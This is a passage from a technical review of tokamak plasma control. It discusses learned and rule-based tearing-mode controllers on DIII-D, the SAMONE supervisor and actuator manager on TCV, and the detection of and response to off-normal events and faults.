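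The policy's command had no effect in the last 300 milliseconds because the power was already at its lower bound. It was there because of the low threshold, k = 0.2. A policy that starts cutting power at a tearability of 0.2 has less left to cut when a real threat appears. The policies with higher thresholds finished their shots, presumably with the same bound in place, so the bound alone does not explain the failure. Removing it would not clearly have fixed the problem, because the k = 0.2 policy might then have cut the heating until the plasma fell into L-mode.

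It is also possible that a deeper cut would not have prevented the mode. Seo and colleagues note that lowering beta_N can make a plasma either more or less stable. *Tearing stable stationary ITER baseline operation in DIII-D* (Bardóczi, Dudkovskaia and colleagues, 2025) attributes 2/1 tearing modes in these ITER-like plasmas to a single root cause, too small a difference in rotation between core and edge. *Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes via machine learning-based gas flow controller* (Brown and Bardoczi) puts the usual limit at a difference of 0.8 kHz between the surfaces where the safety factor is 1 and 2. If the rotation difference in 193277 had fallen below that, reducing beam power would probably not have restored it, because the beams were supplying almost no net torque. One could test this with the rotation profile, which the policy received as an input.

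Most plausibly, the low threshold and the bound together left the policy without an effective response, but it is uncertain whether a response would have saved the shot. Repeating the shot with a k = 0.2 policy trained with the bound would better separate the explanations. If that policy also failed, the setting or the physics would be the more likely cause.

The shot exposes a weakness in adding limits around a trained policy. The policy's inputs were the five profiles, without the actual beam power or its lower bound, so it had no direct indication that its power command had been limited. It also chose power and triangularity as a pair. Once the power could not follow the command, the plasma received a shape chosen for a lower power. A policy trained with the bound could have learned which shape works best at the minimum power.

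Adding the bound to training is easy because the simulator only has to raise any power below the limit to the limit. The limit used in training must match the one operators will use in the experiment, but they may change it between shots. Giving the policy the limit as an input would account for these changes, provided that training covers a range of values.

A supervisor could also compare the requested power with the delivered power. If a gap persists while tearability is rising, the policy has reached its limit on that actuator, and 300 milliseconds is long enough to start another response. In this case the supervisor might even have relaxed the bound, since it protected the plasma's performance rather than the machine. Falling into L-mode would have spoiled the experiment, but on a machine like ITER that could be better than a disruption.

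### The 2020 threshold controller

DIII-D had already tested a machine-learned tearing controller that used a much simpler rule. Fu, Eldon and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance*, trained an ensemble of decision trees on 1,970 shots with tearing modes and 2,000 without. They defined tearability as the likelihood of a 2/1 mode within the next 250 milliseconds. Their tearability values are not comparable with those in the 2024 work, which looked only a tenth as far ahead.

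The controller raised the beam power when tearability was below 0.33 and lowered it when tearability was above 0.35. At a separate alarm level of 0.4, Fu and colleagues thought the plasma needed some other response, such as microwave heating at the island.

In shot 176759, the team left the controller off and increased the beam power steadily. Beta_N reached about 2.45 before a mode locked at 4.1 seconds, and the plasma disrupted about a second later. In 176757, with the controller on, no large mode grew before the ramp-down, but beta_N stayed around 1.75, about 30% below the peak in 176759.

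The predictor's errors caused much of that loss. At a threshold of 0.35, it caught only about 63% of tearing modes, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the stable cases. Fu and colleagues could have caught more than 90% by lowering the threshold to 0.16, but false alarms would have risen to around 10%. The typical warning would also have come more than 600 milliseconds ahead, which they considered too early for control. A missing coil calibration also corrupted one of the predictor's magnetic inputs during these experiments. The controlled shot still succeeded, but neither the predictor nor the control rule could have detected the fault.

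Unlike the 2020 rule, the 2024 policy can change the plasma's shape as well as the beam power, and it learned from predictions of how the plasma would respond to each action. This is useful where tearability falls as beta_N rises, because the right response can then be more beam power. The 2020 rule would cut power, which could make the instability worse.

Seo and colleagues also compare the two controllers by normalised fusion gain, which is proportional to beta_N/q95². Their plasma had a q95 of about 3, compared with 4 in the 2020 test, which raises the gain by a factor of 16/9, or about 1.8, at the same beta_N. Lower q95 favours tearing, as does the lower torque in their plasma. But the experimenters chose q95, so the factor of 1.8 reflects a more demanding plasma and does not by itself show that one controller is better. Showing that would require shots with both controllers under the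 same plasma conditions.

The simpler rule is easier to supervise because anyone reading the log can trace a change in beam power to tearability crossing 0.33 or 0.35, and can predict what the controller will do at any value. However, it could not have handled the situation in 193277, because beam power was its only actuator.

### Steering microwaves instead of cutting beam power

Later DIII-D experiments held the beams constant and used microwaves. An island flattens the pressure inside it, which removes some of the current that the pressure gradient drives, and the missing current lets the island grow. Microwaves aimed at the surface where the safety factor is 2 can replace this current. Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues note in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that doing this continuously works on current machines but uses more microwave power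 than necessary. Their controller aims the microwaves at that surface only when a tearing mode seems likely, and otherwise uses them to drive current elsewhere to maintain a high-performance plasma.

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictor, a survival model that estimates the probability of a tearing mode within a chosen time. Medical researchers use the same kind of model to estimate how long patients will live. The team trained it on 6,050 DIII-D shots, and most of its correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds before the tearing mode. Early warning matters because the mirrors that aim the microwaves turn only about 5 degrees in 100 milliseconds.

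*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold rule that acts on the predicted probability of a tearing mode. The first gyrotron (a microwave source) switches to tearing suppression when the probability passes 10%, the second at 20%, and so on. A filter smooths the probability so that one bad reading does not redirect the microwaves.

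The experiment took 11 shots, and the predictor was right in 82% of them. In the reference shot, 199597, the predicted risk became high at 2.3 seconds and a tearing mode appeared at 2.7 seconds. Shots 199605, 199606 and 199607 repeated the unstable conditions with the steering active, and Farre-Kaga and colleagues report that all three avoided tearing modes. Both of the predictor's failures occurred at lower plasma current, where smaller-scale modes triggered the main one. The predictor could not account for this because its inputs did not include magnetic fluctuations, so a separate detector for the smaller-scale modes would be a useful backup.

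*A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) reanalyzes the same experiment by applying a pattern-finding network to its temperature fluctuations. The network flags renewed tearing activity in shot 199607 at 3.4 seconds, after the suppression. In the reference shot, it flagged activity 0.7 seconds before the mode's onset, so the flag in 199607 may mark a weak precursor that never grew. "Tearing-free" in these experiments probably means free of large modes.

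These controllers run in a common software framework, PACMAN, which has also run the 2024 policy. PACMAN applies minimum and maximum values to commands such as beam power before passing them to the lower-level controllers, many of which have their own limits. A policy trained without those values could therefore have the same problem as in 193277. If an essential input is faulty, PACMAN's controllers issue no command, and if two controllers send conflicting commands to an actuator, PACMAN passes on neither. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a designated ramp-down as a default response.

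Brown and Bardoczi propose a controller that acts on the rotation itself, using ordinary PID logic to adjust gas flow and keep the rotation difference above 0.8 kHz. The learned part only estimates that difference from real-time measurements. They have developed the controller offline, and its commands resemble the gas flows that kept earlier DIII-D shots stable. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) instead proposes planning the microwave heating before the shot.

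*Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes ECHO, the newest DIII-D microwave controller. Its inputs are a target for how the heating should vary across the plasma, the power available from each gyrotron, and any constraints, such as a gyrotron that cannot vary its average power. A neural network predicts where each possible mirror angle would deposit heat. In every control cycle, a search algorithm looks for the combination of angles and powers that comes closest to the target. If a gyrotron fails during the shot, the next search uses only the remaining ones, without retraining. In the experiment, ECHO kept working through gyrotron failures and large changes in the plasma.

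This is easier for ECHO than for the 2024 policy, because ECHO matches a heating profile it is given and does not have to predict whether the plasma will stay stable. Its search also returns the closest match even when too little power remains for a good one. A supervisor would still have to check how far the achievable heating is from the target and decide whether the shot should continue.

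## Supervisor, state monitor and actuator manager on TCV

TCV has a supervisor for this kind of decision. Researchers in Lausanne and Eindhoven described it in three papers published between 2019 and 2021. *Real-time plasma state monitoring and supervisory control on TCV* (Blanken, Felici and colleagues) presents the state monitor and the first version of the supervisor. *Tokamak-agnostic actuator management for multi-task integrated control* (Vu, Blanken and colleagues) presents the actuator manager. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) extends the supervisor to off-normal events, which are plasma conditions or equipment faults outside the planned course of a shot. The whole system is called SAMONE.

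### The four components

Each control cycle starts with reconstruction software, which turns raw measurements into continuous estimates of quantities such as pressure, position and safety factor. Four components then run in order:

| Component | What it does | Example of its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State monitor | Classifies the continuous estimates into discrete states | The 2/1 tearing mode is large and slow |
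| Supervisor | Chooses which tasks are active and how important each one is | Stabilise the 2/1 mode, priority 1 |
| Actuator manager | Divides the available actuators among the active tasks | Launcher 4 to the tearing mode, launcher 6 to pressure control |
| Controllers | Compute commands for their tasks, using only the actuators they have | Aim at the surface where the safety factor is 2, full power |

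The state monitor consists of finite state machines. Each machine is always in exactly one of a few states and changes state when a signal crosses a threshold. One machine labels the rotation of a 2/1 tearing mode as fast, slow or locked. Blanken and colleagues set slightly different thresholds for entering and leaving a state so that noise doesn't flip the label back and forth. For example, the label might change to "slow" below 2 kHz and back to "fast" only above 2.2 kHz (invented figures).

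The monitor, supervisor and actuator manager run a thousand times a second on TCV, but they take longer than a millisecond to react because the software first filters noise out of the signals. Blanken and colleagues considered a delay of 10 milliseconds between an event and the supervisor's decision acceptable for their experiments. Some events are still too fast for the real-time analysis, which in shot 59183 missed a mode that spun up and locked again between 1.6 and 2 seconds.

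The supervisor applies a set of if-then rules to these states and to the time in the shot. Each rule gives a task a priority between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the task is off. In a simulation with artificial signals, Blanken and colleagues gave the stabilisation of two tearing modes these priorities:

| State of the mode | 2/1 mode | 3/2 mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large and slow | 1.0 | 0.95 |
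| Small and slow | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Large and fast | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Small and fast | 0.7 | 0.65 |

A 2/1 mode outranks a 3/2 mode in the same state, but a large, slow 3/2 mode outranks a small, fast 2/1 mode. Pressure control had a priority of 0.6, so any tearing mode outranked it.

Shot 57813 tested a simpler set of rules on the machine. The supervisor first activated a task to prevent a 2/1 mode, using limited power from one microwave launcher (a steerable mirror that aims the beam). A mode appeared anyway at 1.3 seconds. The supervisor then switched to the stabilisation task, and the actuator manager made the launcher's full power available. At 1.8 seconds the manager added a second launcher. The decision chain worked as programmed, but the mode was still present when the shot ended.

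### Tasks and layers

A task is an objective, such as stabilising a 2/1 mode or holding the pressure at a reference value, and a controller is an algorithm used to achieve it. In many earlier designs, controllers selected their own tasks and actuators. A tearing-mode controller, for example, selected whether to prevent a mode or stabilise an existing one, and then took the launchers it needed. This fails when a second controller needs the same launchers. Controllers can also work against each other, since suppressing a tearing mode may require a temporary drop in pressure that a pressure controller would counteract.

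On TCV, the supervisor and actuator manager make these decisions, and the controllers never choose their own actuators. Each active task goes to exactly one controller, but one controller can handle several tasks. Engineers can replace a task's controller without rewriting the supervisor's rules, which would make it easier to swap a classical controller for a learned one or the reverse.

The design also splits the software into two layers. The tokamak-dependent layer contains the reconstruction codes and the code that converts commands into voltages and mirror angles. The tokamak-agnostic layer contains the monitor, supervisor, actuator manager and controllers. Signals in this layer describe every actuator by an amplitude, a position and a type. For a microwave launcher, these might be 0.5 MW, a point 55% of the way from the plasma's centre to its edge, and current drive in the direction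 of the plasma current. For a gas valve, the amplitude is a flow rate.

In principle, engineers can move the system to another tokamak by adapting only the tokamak-dependent layer. They would still have to choose new thresholds, controller gains and references, which operators enter before each shot. Blanken and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between layers was incomplete. Their monitor used the strength of a tearing mode's magnetic signal at TCV's sensors, not the width of the island, so TCV's threshold for a "large" mode would correspond to a different island width on another machine.

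### Allocation as an optimisation problem

The actuator manager receives each task's priority and the range of amplitude, position and type that its controller requests. It also receives the state and limits of every actuator and the previous allocation. An actuator can serve only one task at a time, and a task gets no actuators unless the assignment meets at least the minimum of its request. Operators can mark actuators as preferred or excluded for a task.

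Vu and colleagues search the allocations that meet these conditions for the one with the lowest cost. The cost function accounts for task priorities and penalises switching an actuator on, moving it to another task or pointing it somewhere new. It also favours satisfying as many tasks as possible with as few actuators as possible.

The general form of such a problem, as Maljaars and Felici, in *Actuator allocation for integrated control in tokamaks*, write it, is:

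minimise J(z) = zᵀHz + fᵀz, subject to Az ≤ b and z_min ≤ z ≤ z_max, with some entries of z restricted to integers.

For every possible connection, such as one between a power source and a launcher, the vector z holds two unknowns, the power that flows and a 0 or 1 for whether the connection is active. H and f contain the weights that determine how heavily an allocation is penalized. A and b express physical restrictions, for example that a source can feed only one launcher at a time.

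As a small example, suppose that two launchers of 0.5 MW each point at the plasma's centre when a 2/1 mode appears. Stabilising the mode has priority 1, pressure control has priority 0.8, and each task requests 1 MW. Take a simplified, invented cost:

J = 1.0·u₁² + 0.8·u₂² + 0.05·m

Here u₁ is the unmet fraction of the stabilisation request, u₂ is the unmet fraction of the pressure request, and m is the number of launchers that have to move.

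| Allocation | u₁ | u₂ | m | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both launchers to the mode | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| One launcher to each task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both launchers to pressure control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The manager would give one launcher to each task, and leaving a launcher idle would have a higher cost than any of these options. If the cost used u instead of u², the three totals would be 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and the mode would get both launchers. The priorities are the same in both cases, so anyone checking such a system has to look at both the priorities and the cost function. Once the mode disappears, its term drops out, and the cost is 0.05 if both launchers return to pressure control and 0.20 if they stay divided.

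Shot 58821 on TCV followed this pattern, with the same two priorities. When the monitor detected a 2/1 mode, the manager assigned launcher 4 to stabilisation and launcher 6 to pressure control. After the mode disappeared, it assigned both launchers to pressure control. A programmed rise in the pressure reference later triggered another mode, and the manager divided the launchers again.

Pressure control had too little power to reach its reference while the mode was present. The two launchers also shared a power supply and had to deliver about the same power, so the stabilisation task set the power for both and the pressure controller could only aim its launcher.

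The manager also depends on accurate information about which actuators are available. In shot 62441, it assigned the neutral beam to pressure control about a tenth of a second before the beam could fire, because an operator had set a later start time that the real-time system did not receive. The controller's integral term kept accumulating error until the beam came on, and the pressure then overshot.

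The allocation problems in the TCV experiments were small, with at most three microwave sources and one neutral beam (Pajares, 2024). On ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, four microwave sources and five possible targets give 6⁴ = 1,296 options, since each source can also stay idle. A computer there evaluated all of them in under 0.3 milliseconds. For ITER's 24 microwave sources and 11 launchers, Maljaars and Felici count about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ options with the same number of targets, so they use a solver that can find a good allocation without evaluating every option.

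Vu and colleagues tested their own actuator manager in a simulation of a simplified set of ITER's heating systems. One of the two neutral beams was used to control the safety factor profile and the other to control pressure. When the first beam failed, the manager reassigned the second to the safety factor profile and gave pressure control two radio-wave antennas instead. The simulation did not model the plasma, so it tested the allocation logic but not whether the plasma would have tolerated the change.

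### From danger level to control scenario

SAMONE adds a chain of decisions for off-normal events. The supervisor first rates the danger of each event as none, low, medium, high or extreme. A second state machine, specific to that event, converts the danger into one of five reaction levels:

| Reaction level | Type of scenario | Typical content | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Normal | The planned tasks | Yes |
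| 1 | Recovery | The planned tasks plus a corrective one | Yes |
| 2 | Backup | New references, such as a different pressure target, plus corrective tasks | Yes |
| 3 | Soft shutdown | A controlled ramp-down | No |
| 4 | Mitigation | Tasks that limit the damage from a disruption | No |

A control scenario is a list of prioritised tasks that operators prepare before the shot. The supervisor selects one scenario based on the reaction levels of all the events together. The actuator manager and controllers then carry out its tasks and don't need information about what went wrong. Because levels 3 and 4 are irreversible, a false alarm at either level ends the experiment, while a false alarm at level 1 may only reduce performance.

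The danger and reaction scales are separate because equally large disturbances can have very different consequences. Vu and colleagues illustrate this with two tearing modes. A 4/3 mode mainly reduces neutron production, so its reaction level never goes above 1. A 2/1 mode can cause a disruption, so its reaction level can be anything up to 4.

| 2/1 mode | 4/3 mode | Selected scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
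| Medium danger, reaction 2 | No or low danger, reaction 0 | Backup |
| Extreme danger, reaction 4 | Medium danger or above, reaction 1 | Mitigation |

In the backup scenario, one controller aims microwaves at the 2/1 mode, a PID controller adjusts the heating to follow a new pressure reference, and a third controller replays a heating programme set before the shot. In the mitigation scenario, the 4/3 mode still warrants recovery, but the more serious reaction takes precedence.

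With only one scenario of each type, the supervisor can follow the highest reaction level. With several recovery scenarios, it needs a table, because the right scenario depends on which events are active. The two tearing modes have 5 × 2 = 10 combinations of reaction levels, which is manageable. Ten events with five levels each would have almost ten million combinations, so designers would have to group them or use the highest level instead.

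Some combinations of events are also more dangerous than the events alone. A locked mode with a low danger level becomes significant if the plasma is radiating more power than before. Vu and colleagues handle this by defining the combination as an event with its own danger and reaction levels. This keeps the supervisor's logic simple, but someone has to anticipate each combination before the shot.

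Blanken and colleagues warn that a large, manually designed supervisor can contain blocking situations, where the system reaches a state from which it cannot return to a desired one. They suggest deriving the supervisor from formal requirements, using control engineering methods that guarantee it will not block, but they had not yet done this on TCV.

### The density-limit approach in shot 65566

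Vu and colleagues tested SAMONE in TCV shot 65566, which used no learned controller. They heated an H-mode plasma with a neutral beam and increased the gas flow to push the plasma towards the density limit, beyond which it tends to lose confinement and disrupt.

Real-time software calculated the plasma's edge density and its H factor, which compares how well the plasma holds its energy with an empirical prediction. On a graph of these two quantities, a line marks the empirical disruption limit. The supervisor used the distance d from that line, which is positive on the safe side and negative beyond it. Three thresholds on d determined the response:

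| Distance | Scenario | Beam power | Gas flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the first threshold | Normal | 0.65 MW | Constant, then rising fast |
| Between the first and second thresholds | Normal, with disruption-avoidance tasks | Increasing from 0.65 MW as d falls | Rising slowly |
| Below the second threshold, at d = 0 | Recovery | Maximum, 1.3 MW | Constant |
| Below the third threshold, beyond the limit | Soft shutdown | Reduced to zero | Reduced to zero |

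The supervisor also watched how much of the beam's 1.3 MJ energy allowance the shot had used, and would have rated the danger as high at 95%. Vu and colleagues assigned these reaction levels to the two events:

| Danger level | Reaction to density | Reaction to beam energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 |
| High | 1 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3 | 3 |

In a conference presentation of the same work, *Integrated real-time supervisory control actuator management for handling of off-normal-events* (Vu, Sauter and colleagues, 2020), a high danger level for density instead leads straight to soft shutdown. The difference did not affect this shot, because the density danger level never went above medium and the beam stayed within its energy allowance.

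As the density rose, d fell below the first threshold. The supervisor kept the normal scenario, but the disruption-avoidance tasks added beam power and slowed the increase in gas flow. When d reached zero, the supervisor switched to recovery, which called for full beam power and held the gas flow constant. The plasma disrupted before d reached the third threshold, so the soft shutdown never started.

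An early draft of the paper calls this unfortunate. The accepted version explains that the team chose the thresholds so that the plasma would approach the limit slowly and then disrupt, because they wanted to study the physics. It also says that the third threshold was not yet well determined. The supervisor followed its settings correctly, but the shot was not a fair test of whether it could prevent a disruption. A better test would repeat the approach with the shutdown threshold on the safe side of the limit.

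The shot does show how much the meaning of a danger level depends on its thresholds. Here, "medium" danger meant that the plasma had already reached the disruption limit, although the name suggests an early warning. Blanken and colleagues had already made the more general point that the physical meaning of the states is arbitrary as long as users choose the thresholds. Engineers reviewing a supervisor therefore need the numerical thresholds and the evidence behind them, not only the names of the levels.

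A shutdown threshold also has to leave enough time to act. If d falls at a rate v, and detection and response together take a time τ, the threshold must be at least v·τ above the limit. For example, if d falls by 0.5 per second and the response takes 0.2 seconds (both invented figures), the margin must be at least 0.1, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the limit itself. Slowing the gas ramp reduces v and therefore the margin needed. Too large a margin would end shots that could have continued safely. Vu and colleagues planned to collect more data and use machine learning to find better thresholds.

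A long enough recovery would also have reached the beam's energy limit, raising the energy danger to high and triggering a soft shutdown. At 0.65 MW, the beam takes 1.9 seconds to use 95% of its 1.3 MJ, but at 1.3 MW it takes only 0.95 seconds. Shutting down is probably the right outcome, since a plasma that needs full power to survive should not continue until the power runs out. But designers have to check for such interactions, where the response to one event affects another.

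### Where a neural controller would fit

A policy that requests heating power would fit into this scheme much like any other controller. The supervisor would activate its task, and the actuator manager would assign it a range of power. The policy would have to stay within that range and produce a request for the next cycle, which a small piece of conventional code could do.

The policy in DIII-D shot 193277 had no input for the lower bound on its beam power. On TCV, every controller receives the limits of its assigned actuators as a standard input. A learned controller would still need training across a range of limits, because the actuator manager can reassign one of the controller's actuators to a more important task during the shot.

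A policy like the one Degrave and colleagues ran on TCV commands all 19 coils itself, so it leaves the actuator manager little to allocate. The supervisor could still change the policy's targets within the range covered in training, for example by requesting a lower plasma current, or it could assign magnetic control to a classical controller. But the published tests of the supervisor dealt with heating and gas, not the coils, and transferring control of an unstable plasma is harder than redirecting a microwave beam.

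This kind of supervisor would also be too slow for the fastest failures. Over the 10 milliseconds that Blanken and colleagues accepted, an uncontrolled vertical displacement on TCV would grow by a factor of about 4 at an elongation of 1.44, but by a factor of more than a million at 1.9, where the plasma would hit the wall well before the 10 milliseconds had passed. The supervisor can respond to a rising density or a growing tearing mode, but a directly controlled, highly elongated plasma needs a much faster fallback.

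Coils can also be shared when the controller leaves some freedom in how to use them, because different combinations of coil currents can produce nearly the same plasma shape. *Dynamic steady-state coil current allocation for plasma shape control* (Tenaglia, Masocco and Mele, 2024), a study for TCV, uses this freedom to choose better coil currents while disturbing the shape as little as possible. *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm* (2025) reports experiments on TCV in which software solved a quadratic optimisation problem during the shot to keep the coils away from their current limits.

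A similar algorithm could probably run between a neural network that sets coil-current targets, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, and the classical loops that track those targets. Placing one after a policy that outputs voltages would be harder, because the algorithm would first have to predict the resulting currents.

*Overview of the TCV digital real-time plasma control system and its applications* (Pesamosca, Felici and colleagues, 2024) reports that the supervisor, actuator manager and event monitor have moved to TCV's upgraded control system. That system also uses neural networks to analyse the plasma in real time, so learned components are already used for sensing. *Static actuator-sharing algorithm for concurrent control of multiple plasma properties* (Paruchuri, Graber and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that accounts for how one controller's actions affect the quantities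 that others control, a problem Maljaars and Felici had left to other parts of the control system.

The three papers that introduced TCV's supervisor report no shots in which it oversaw a learned controller. They appeared before Degrave and colleagues published the first learned magnetic control on the machine, so they cannot show whether the supervisor was active during those later shots. Even if it was, the protection it offered would depend on which events it monitored, where the thresholds were, and whether any of its scenarios could take control of the coils from the policy.

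## Detecting off-normal events and choosing a response

A supervisor's software can detect an event that has already begun, such as an island that has started to grow, or forecast one before it begins. Strait and colleagues explain why the control system needs both. A trigger for disruption mitigation can be a yes or no and may come as late as 30 milliseconds before the thermal quench. A warning meant to save the shot has to come earlier and identify the problem, because the control system must choose an actuator and wait for the plasma to respond. Most real-time systems compare a few individual signals with thresholds. Crossing a high threshold triggers mitigation, and crossing a lower one can trigger a milder response.

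Detecting one off-normal event often makes it possible to forecast the next. *Tokamak Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting (DECAF) and Progress on Real-Time Implementation* (Sabbagh, 2022) gives an example from a shot on NSTX, a spherical tokamak in Princeton. A rotating island appeared at 0.490 seconds and locked 45 milliseconds later. The plasma met the criterion for a vertical displacement 77 milliseconds after the island appeared and disrupted at 80 milliseconds. Software that reacted to the island would have had 80 milliseconds to act before the disruption, compared with 3 milliseconds if it had waited for the vertical displacement.

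Equipment faults need different treatment from plasma events. In *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal and Fault Response System for Robust Tokamak Operation*, Eidietis, Humphreys and colleagues use "fault" for hardware failures and "off-normal" for plasma events. Some off-normal events, such as tearing modes, are expected but still need an unscheduled response. Software has to infer plasma events from measurements, whereas a failed power supply can often signal its failure directly. A fault may also disable the actuator the response would have used.

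### Signals, tests and the time left

| Event | Signal | Test | Time left to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VDE | Fast magnetic probes and flux loops | Distance from target, speed, and their product | A few milliseconds |
| Rotating tearing mode | Oscillating field at the wall | Amplitude above a threshold, or falling frequency | 180 ms until locking in the DIII-D example, 45 ms in the NSTX shot |
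| Locked mode | Static n = 1 field | Amplitude above a threshold | Most often 270 ms in disruptive cases on DIII-D, 35 ms in the NSTX shot |
| Unexpected plasma current | Measured minus requested current | Deviation above a threshold | Almost none if a thermal quench caused it |
| Lost power supply or sensor | Status signals, commanded against measured current, duplicate sensors | Fault signal or persistent mismatch | Milliseconds for vertical control, usually longer for heating |

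The vertical test needs fast signals. Zamkovska, Sabbagh and colleagues (2024), in *DECAF cross-device characterization of tokamak disruptions*, take the plasma's vertical position and velocity from magnetic sensors sampled at 10 kHz. They found this direct measurement more accurate for this purpose than the position from equilibrium software, which they had used previously. The code compares displacement, speed and the product of the two with thresholds, adds up the results and issues a warning from level 1 to level 3. If the code keeps the product's sign, the product is positive only while the plasma is moving away from its target, so it can distinguish this motion from a return towards the target. The thresholds differ between machines, and the team derived them from experimental data.

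Tearing modes need two detectors, one for rotating islands and one for locked islands. A rotating island produces an oscillating signal in a pickup coil at the wall. When the island locks, the oscillation stops, so a detector that measured only the oscillation could not distinguish locking from the mode disappearing. A locked-mode detector therefore compares the slowly varying field on opposite sides of the ring. A 2/1 island has n = 1, meaning its magnetic pattern repeats once the long way around the ring. Subtracting the two measurements cancels the symmetric part of the field and leaves the n = 1 part, although software also has to remove any contribution from the machine's own coils. TCV's state monitor tracks locked-mode amplitude separately from the rotating modes. *Real-time plasma event monitoring and supervisory control on TCV* (Blanken, Felici and colleagues, 2017) also describes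 a plan to extrapolate an island's falling frequency to estimate when it will lock.

Strait and colleagues cite a database from several tokamaks that gives a way to scale the critical amplitude of a locked mode with machine size, so the threshold for a new machine can be estimated from existing data. They also cite an analysis of DIII-D in which the distance between the island's outer edge and the plasma surface was a key factor in whether a locked mode led to a disruption. Software can measure the amplitude with a few loops, but calculating that distance requires the positions of the island and the plasma boundary.

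A simple locked-mode detector remains useful alongside a trained one. In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025), a neural network alone missed about 10% of the disruptions in the test shots, but the network and the locked-mode detector together caught almost all of them.

Unexpected plasma current is harder to interpret. A slow deviation may mean that the solenoid can no longer sustain the required current, and there may be time to end the shot gently. A sudden spike often follows a thermal quench, and by then only mitigation can help. Zamkovska and colleagues give the current deviation three warning levels, as they do for the vertical test. In shot 45473 on MAST-U, a British spherical tokamak, a current spike came first, followed by the deviation alarm and then the vertical displacement. Their algorithm for recognising spikes and quenches runs only after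 the shot. They say a real-time version would need supporting evidence, such as a temperature collapse, because many spikes are harmless.

The usual approach for equipment is duplication. *NSTX-U DCPS, PCS, and Shutdown Handler* (Gerhardt, 2014) describes a coil protection system on NSTX-U, the upgraded NSTX, that runs at 5 kHz and measures every coil current with two independent sensors. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but can't show which one is wrong. According to Erickson (2014), the system declares a fault if a calculated quantity is over its limit, if it could cross the limit before the next cycle in the worst case, or if a disruption before the next cycle would push it over. KSTAR has two parallel systems for detecting a loss of superconductivity in its coils, and an alarm from either one is enough, according to Yonekawa. This reduces the chance of missing a real fault but increases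 false alarms.

### Thresholds and confirmation times

A threshold alone makes a poor detector because noise crosses it too. One remedy is hysteresis, which TCV's monitor applies by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. Another is to require the signal to stay over the threshold for a minimum time before the software declares an event. Blanken and colleagues found that fast detection and few false detections are conflicting aims when signals are noisy.

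A vertical displacement shows how sharp the conflict can be. Suppose that the plasma drifts away at a growth rate of 800 per second, so that its displacement z follows z = z₀·e^(800t). Let the detection threshold be 1 cm, and suppose that the coils can still bring the plasma back from anything under 5 cm. The plasma covers that distance in ln(5)/800 seconds, or 2.0 milliseconds. The software takes a reading every 0.5 milliseconds, and noise alone puts 1% of readings over the threshold. In a 5-second flat top there are 10,000 readings, so the expected number of false alarms is about 10,000 × 0.01^k if the software requires k readings in a row:

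| Readings required | Added delay | False alarms per shot | Displacement at the alarm | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 ms | 100 | 1.0 cm | 2.0 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 ms | 1 | 1.5 cm | 1.5 ms |
| 3 | 1.0 ms | 0.01 | 2.2 cm | 1.0 ms |
| 4 | 1.5 ms | 0.0001 | 3.3 cm | 0.5 ms |

Apart from the growth rate, these figures are invented. Three readings seem best here, giving one false alarm in a hundred shots and using half the reaction time. With real noise, a disturbance that pushes one reading over the threshold tends to push the next one over as well, so extra readings remove fewer false alarms than in this example. For a locked mode with 270 milliseconds to go, a confirmation time of 10 milliseconds would use less than 4% of the time, so the number of readings hardly matters.

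The right alarm setting also depends on the response it triggers. Engineers can let an alarm go off early if it only lowers the plasma's elongation, but not if it fires the gas injection system.

The growth rate of 800 per second comes from DIII-D. *Development and experimental qualification of novel disruption prevention techniques on DIII-D* (Barr, Sammuli and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that estimates in real time how fast the plasma would drift if vertical control stopped. When the estimate comes close to a safety limit, the controller lowers the elongation and adjusts the gap to the inner wall. It prevented VDEs at average growth rates of up to 800 per second. Because the controller acts before the plasma moves, it avoids the problem in the table.

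### The off-normal and fault response system on DIII-D

DIII-D's supervisor for these events is the off-normal and fault response (ONFR) system. Like TCV's supervisor, it uses a finite-state machine, and its states are modes of operation. Each state has its own responses and can have its own rules for which events move the system to which other states. With the same detector, a growing island might lead to microwave heating during the normal programme and to a faster shutdown if the ramp-down has already begun. Engineers draw the states and transitions in Matlab's graphical tool Stateflow and export them as code to the plasma control system.

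The developers' priorities, in order, are to protect the machine, avoid unnecessary mitigation (which delays the next shot), and keep as much of the current shot as possible. *Implementing a finite-state off-normal and fault response system for robust disruption avoidance* (Eidietis, Sammuli and colleagues, 2018) lists four abilities such a system needs: responding to successive events, returning to the normal programme after a recovery, handling several events at once, and deciding which response gets an actuator when two need it.

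Their most complex demonstration used several of these in a single DIII-D shot. A strong 2/1 tearing mode appeared, and ONFR aimed microwaves at it. The plasma then became too dense. Above a certain density, a plasma reflects microwaves, and the reflected microwaves can damage the machine, so ONFR switched them off. The mode's magnetic island then locked, meaning it stopped rotating. ONFR applied a rotating magnetic field that dragged the island slowly around the ring. It also turned the microwaves back on, presumably because the density had fallen enough, and pulsed them so that they heated the island's centre each time it came past. The plasma ramped down safely, and no operator intervened.

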